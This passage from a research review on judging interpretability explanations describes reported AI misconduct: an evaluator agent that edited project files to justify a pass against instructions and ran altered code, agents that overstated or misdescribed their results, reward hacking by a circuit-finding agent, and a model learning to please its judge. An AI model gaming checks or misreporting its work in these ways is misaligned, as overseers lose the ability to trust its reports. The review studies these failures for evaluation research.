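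Sheshadri and colleagues limited this problem by developing their tools on only 12 of the 56 models, covering six of the 14 behaviours. Their overall success rates include those six behaviours, so the rates for the other eight are a fairer guide. Mueller and colleagues keep some test prompts private, which protects against fitting a method to the prompts but not against fitting it to a mechanism that is already public.

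In the safest control, someone else plants a mechanism after the researcher has fixed the method, and reveals it only after the researcher has submitted an explanation. This takes a lot of work when only eight of 30 attempts at planting succeed. New mutants of an existing circuit take much less work, and a sceptical colleague can make them using rules that the researcher hasn't seen.

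## People and language models as judges of explanations

Nobody deliberately built most of the mechanisms that researchers want to explain into the model, so a person or a language model often has to judge whether an explanation is right. The judge usually decides whether the explanation matches a published one, whether a label such as "French text" predicts when a feature is active, or whether a study's evidence supports its conclusion. These questions are all easier to answer than whether the explanation is true, and the answer to any of them can be yes even when the explanation is false.

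### Matching a published explanation

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could reproduce human researchers' conclusions about six circuits. Two were circuits for IOI, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four were for filling in a later year, forming acronyms, recalling an object's colour and tracking which box each object is in.

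The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's components. It could view a head's attention pattern, patch activations, and check which words a component's output favours. In each round it analysed the latest results, wrote several hypotheses and chose the next experiments. After an average of 4.5 rounds per component, it wrote a short description. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions.

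Another model, GPT-5, judged the agent's descriptions. It compared the agent's description of each component with the published descriptions of the circuit's groups and chose the closest. The agent scored a point if the human researchers had assigned the component to that group. GPT-5 matched the agent's group descriptions in the same way. A further measure used no judge and counted how many components the agent had grouped as the researchers did.

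The agent and a much simpler system both did fairly well, though they usually fell short of a perfect match. In the simpler system, Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and described each component in one pass. Haklay and colleagues think this comparison leaves out an advantage of the agent, which can test its ideas on new prompts. But the extra experiments may have done little to improve the explanations, and the scores don't show which is true.

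Choosing the closest description is also a lenient test. In one run, the agent concluded that head 9.9 is specialised for human social interactions and doesn't respond to companies. The published account of the name movers includes neither claim, but it is the closest of the six descriptions, so the extra claims wouldn't affect the score whether they were right or wrong. On the box-tracking circuit, an agent that gave every head the same description could score over 60%, because the published account puts 40 of the 64 heads in one group.

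### Published answers that are wrong or already known

The published explanations were not always reliable. One describes head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. That is still far above chance, and the head might behave more consistently on IOI prompts, so the label may be incomplete rather than wrong. But an agent that described the head more accurately could lose a point for it.

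The box-tracking circuit has a similar problem. Its largest group of heads supposedly fetches the correct object, but one of them, head 24.5, attended most to that object in only 17% of 500 examples. In 66% of the examples, the word its output favoured most was one of the wrong objects.

The models may also have memorised the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed most of the heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and its explanations were imperfect even though it could recall most of the published circuit. A model may therefore be relying on memory rather than the evidence even when it makes mistakes and doesn't mention recognising the task.

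The team mixed the experimental results with shuffled copies to separate memory from reasoning. Accuracy on IOI fell sharply once more than 70% of each result came from the shuffled copy, so Claude was not only reciting the published account. With less noise, accuracy hardly changed. Claude may have still detected the pattern, or it may have filled the gaps from memory.

A language model can guess how a circuit works even if it doesn't remember the circuit. Claude said it didn't know the box-tracking circuit, but after seeing one example prompt it proposed a procedure much like the published one: link each object to its box, find the box in the question, and copy its object. A plausible account of how any system might do the task can therefore match the account of how the model being studied does it.

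Replication works as a pseudo-oracle only if the second explanation is independent of the first. An agent that has read the original paper can repeat the original's mistakes, and a judge that has also read the paper may accept them as correct.

Circuits with planted answers reduce this risk, but a judge still has to compare the agent's wording with the right answer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* uses two model judges and keeps the lower score, partly because models can favour their own writing. The researchers compared these scores with human ratings of 68 descriptions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.76 between the models and the people, and 0.83 between the two people. Model judges can therefore compare two descriptions fairly reliably when one is known to be right. This is much easier than judging an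 explanation of an unknown mechanism.

### Exchanging components with the same description

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. Exchanging the weights of two heads should hardly change the model's output if the heads do the same job, and should change it more if they do different jobs. This metamorphic relation requires both sameness within groups and difference between them, so an agent can't pass by putting every head in one group.

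For each pair of heads, the team swapped the weights that determine where the heads attend and, in a separate test, the weights that determine what they write. They measured how much each swap changed the model's next-token probabilities on 40 prompts, then averaged the two results to get a distance between the heads.

A silhouette score then shows how well a set of groups fits these distances. For one head, let a be its average distance from the other heads in its group and b its average distance from the nearest other group. Its score is

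(b − a) / max(a, b)

so a head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.4 scores 0.5. The average over all heads can range from −1 to 1.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups | One-pass groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
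| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The figures for the two AI systems are averages over several runs. Published groups scored higher than random ones for every circuit, so the score reflects something about what the heads do. For four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree better with the published groups. For IOI in Pythia-160M, score and agreement were almost unrelated.

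Even the published groups score far below 1. Exchanging two heads that do the same job may still disrupt the model if they are in different layers, because they receive different inputs. This would be a false fail. A false pass is also possible, because exchanging two heads with different jobs might change very little if backup heads compensate for the damage.

The test also doesn't use the descriptions. An agent that grouped the name movers correctly but described them as verb detectors would get the same score as one that described them correctly. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept that addresses only some of the problems they found.

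### Labels that predict activations

For a single neuron or feature, a judge can check a label against activations rather than against a published account. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label neurons in GPT-2 XL from text that activated them. A model then used only the label to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of other text. They scored each label by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

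In two tests that take less compute, the judge gives yes-or-no answers. In detection, the judge reads a passage and decides whether it fits the label. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) scores both by balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on examples that activate the feature and its accuracy on examples that don't.

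Labels that are too broad can score very well when judges see only the inputs that activate a neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that responds to pets. Suppose the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" fits every image that activates the neuron, so the judge gives it full marks. It also fits the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which don't activate the neuron, but the judge never sees those images.

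Including inactive examples in a test may not reveal that a label is too broad, because most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on one passage in 1,000, and its label fits those passages and an equal number of others. Half of the passages that fit the label don't activate the feature, yet the label's balanced accuracy is about 99.95%. A test with 50 random inactive passages would have only about a 5% chance of including at least one that the label wrongly fits.

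Oikarinen and colleagues tested the metrics themselves. They took a correct set of examples for a concept, doubled it by adding random ones, and checked whether the score fell. In a second test, they removed half of the correct examples instead. Only five of 18 metrics passed both tests, including correlation and the F1 score, which combines the share of active examples that a label covers with the share of covered examples that are active. Balanced accuracy failed. Correlation no longer passed when half the examples came from the text that activates the neuron most, which is similar to how Bills and colleagues chose their examples.

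A better metric can't make up for missing data. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears only after "Hello" in the dataset, the label "Tom" gets a perfect score. A label can also be accurate but fit many features equally well. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes testing whether a label distinguishes its feature from similar ones, though the result depends on which similar features the researcher picks.

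Judges could score well without reading the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing tests of GPT-2 small features stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for studying features. The site had cropped most of the active examples so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. That token was therefore marked in most active examples, but it was almost never marked in inactive ones. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the labels averaged 0.838.

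Neuronpedia didn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. But a rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on the uncertain part of the reconstruction, still scored 0.969. That score doesn't show that the models used such shortcuts, and they rarely made the same mistake in the few cases where the middle-token rule was wrong. Chen also didn't find that the cropping changed which features had the best labels.

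The results show that a score of 0.838 is weak evidence that a label is right. Chen recommends reporting the best score possible without the label and repeating the test with labels shuffled between features. On text cut at random places, one model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it was given the right labels and at 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones. The difference shows that the model was using the labels, even though 0.331 is much lower than 0.838.

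### Raising a score without improving the explanation

People who know how a test works can also aim for a high score directly. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* for explanations that highlight the words behind a model's decision. One common score, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed. If the model is 70% confident that a review is positive and 40% confident without the highlighted words, the score is 0.3.

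Hsia and colleagues added a detector for missing words. The original model still answers as usual on a complete review. If the highlighted words are missing, the system gives zero confidence to the original answer, which raises the score in the example to 0.7. On a set of film reviews, this trick raised one method's average score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the model's predictions or explanations for complete reviews. Randomly highlighted words scored 0.65 with the trick, while the best real method scored 0.38 without it.

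Only someone who controls the model can use the trick, so it matters most when a model's developer also reports how well the model can be explained. The same weakness could affect circuits, because a network could learn to detect ablated activations and respond to them differently.

A search method can find a high-scoring false explanation without anyone intending it. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained an agent by reinforcement learning to find circuits in GPT-2 small. The agent starts with 3,000 candidate connections and earns a reward for removing them, with a large penalty if faithfulness falls below a target. Khadka warns that the resulting circuit could be a case of reward hacking, meaning that it earns the reward without being the real mechanism, and therefore adds three checks:

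- Recovery: the circuit should contain the components that human researchers found.
- Necessity: removing the circuit from the model should destroy the behaviour.
- Specificity: a random circuit of the same size should be unfaithful.

For six new behaviours, the circuits contained 42 of the 44 published components. Removing the circuits, or replacing them with random ones, brought faithfulness close to zero.

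These checks rule out some false circuits but can't detect unnecessary connections. For the choice of pronoun in sentences such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", the agent's circuit had 628 connections, or 390 after further training, and passed all three checks. ACDC found a circuit with only 67 connections that was more than 90% faithful. Large circuits also make recovery easier, because they include more components of every kind. The agent only searches for connections, so none of the checks tests what the components do.

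If a language model is rewarded when a judge approves its explanations, it could learn to write explanations that the judge accepts, whether or not they are true.

### Rerunning the study

A reviewer who reads only the report has to trust that the experiments produced the reported results. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, which checks this by running the code. It compares the plan, the code and the conclusions, repeats the experiments without seeing the original report, and tests whether the findings extend to new models or data. It then answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions.

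The team tried it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and ten by people. In one, an agent studying IOI concluded that its results strongly supported its hypothesis, although its circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference. The negative sign means that the circuit slightly preferred the wrong name on average. Another agent claimed to have found an important circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, but removing that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

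A careful reader could have caught both errors from the numbers alone, but others were visible only in the code. In a project on acronyms, an agent computed its main score on just the first 20 examples and didn't mention this in the report. The score was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full dataset, so using the subset didn't inflate the result, but the report still misdescribed the experiment.

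MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checklist answers, compared with about 45% for versions that couldn't run the code. The experts found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. In one of the 20 it missed, an agent had presented a figure from translation alone as an average over several tasks.

The agreement rate warrants caution. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them reviewed each project. MechEvalAgent also failed an item if any of three runs failed it, which catches more real problems but produces more false alarms. If each run had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one across the three runs would be about 14%.

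In early trials, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, even though it had been told not to, so the team restricted its access and tracked every change. It also sometimes ran altered code instead of the original.

Rerunning a study's code can show that its numbers are real and that its conclusion doesn't contradict them, but not that the explanation is true, because a false explanation can rest on reproducible experiments. Yavuz's neurons for capital cities, for example, would have passed the same four tests again.

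### How a reviewer gets from a score to "the model understands"

A reviewer who reads that a circuit for IOI has a faithfulness score of 90% might conclude that the model understands who receives the drink. That conclusion takes five steps, and each depends on an assumption the reviewer may not notice.

| From | To | Unstated assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The score is 90% | The circuit accounts for 90% of the behaviour | 0% means that nothing is explained, and errors don't cancel in the average |
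| The circuit accounts for the behaviour | The circuit is the mechanism | No rival circuit would score as well, under this ablation or another |
| The circuit is the mechanism | Its heads do what the explanation claims | Wrong descriptions would have lowered the score |
| The heads do this on the test prompts | The model does the task this way | The model uses the same mechanism on other prompts |
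| The model does the task this way | The model understands who receives the drink | Nothing could work this way without understanding |

Several weak steps in a row can leave little support for the conclusion. If each of five steps had an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all five were right would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

The third step is the easiest to correct, because a faithfulness score doesn't depend on anyone's description of the heads.

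Unlike the earlier steps, the last step can't be supported or undermined by a circuit score. The three-step algorithm never uses the fact that John is giving something to someone, so it would produce the same answer for "John took a drink from". If the model used only this algorithm, the 90% would be evidence that it can do the task without understanding giving. But GPT-2 small usually gets the answer right even when both names are repeated, which the algorithm can't explain. The reviewer therefore can't conclude either that the model understands giving or that it only drops repeated names.

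Expert reviewers can make these mistakes too. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) discusses two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for them to be compared. Lan and colleagues recommend recording the experiments and assumptions behind each claim so that reviewers can check each step separately. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

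Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest another standard for reviewers, that a good explanation should be hard to vary. If changing a detail doesn't make the explanation fit the evidence any worse, the evidence doesn't support that detail. The 90% figure therefore doesn't support the descriptions of the name movers and the S-inhibition heads, because swapping the two descriptions would leave the figure unchanged. Wang and colleagues' test of the position signal does support them, because the swapped descriptions couldn't explain its result.
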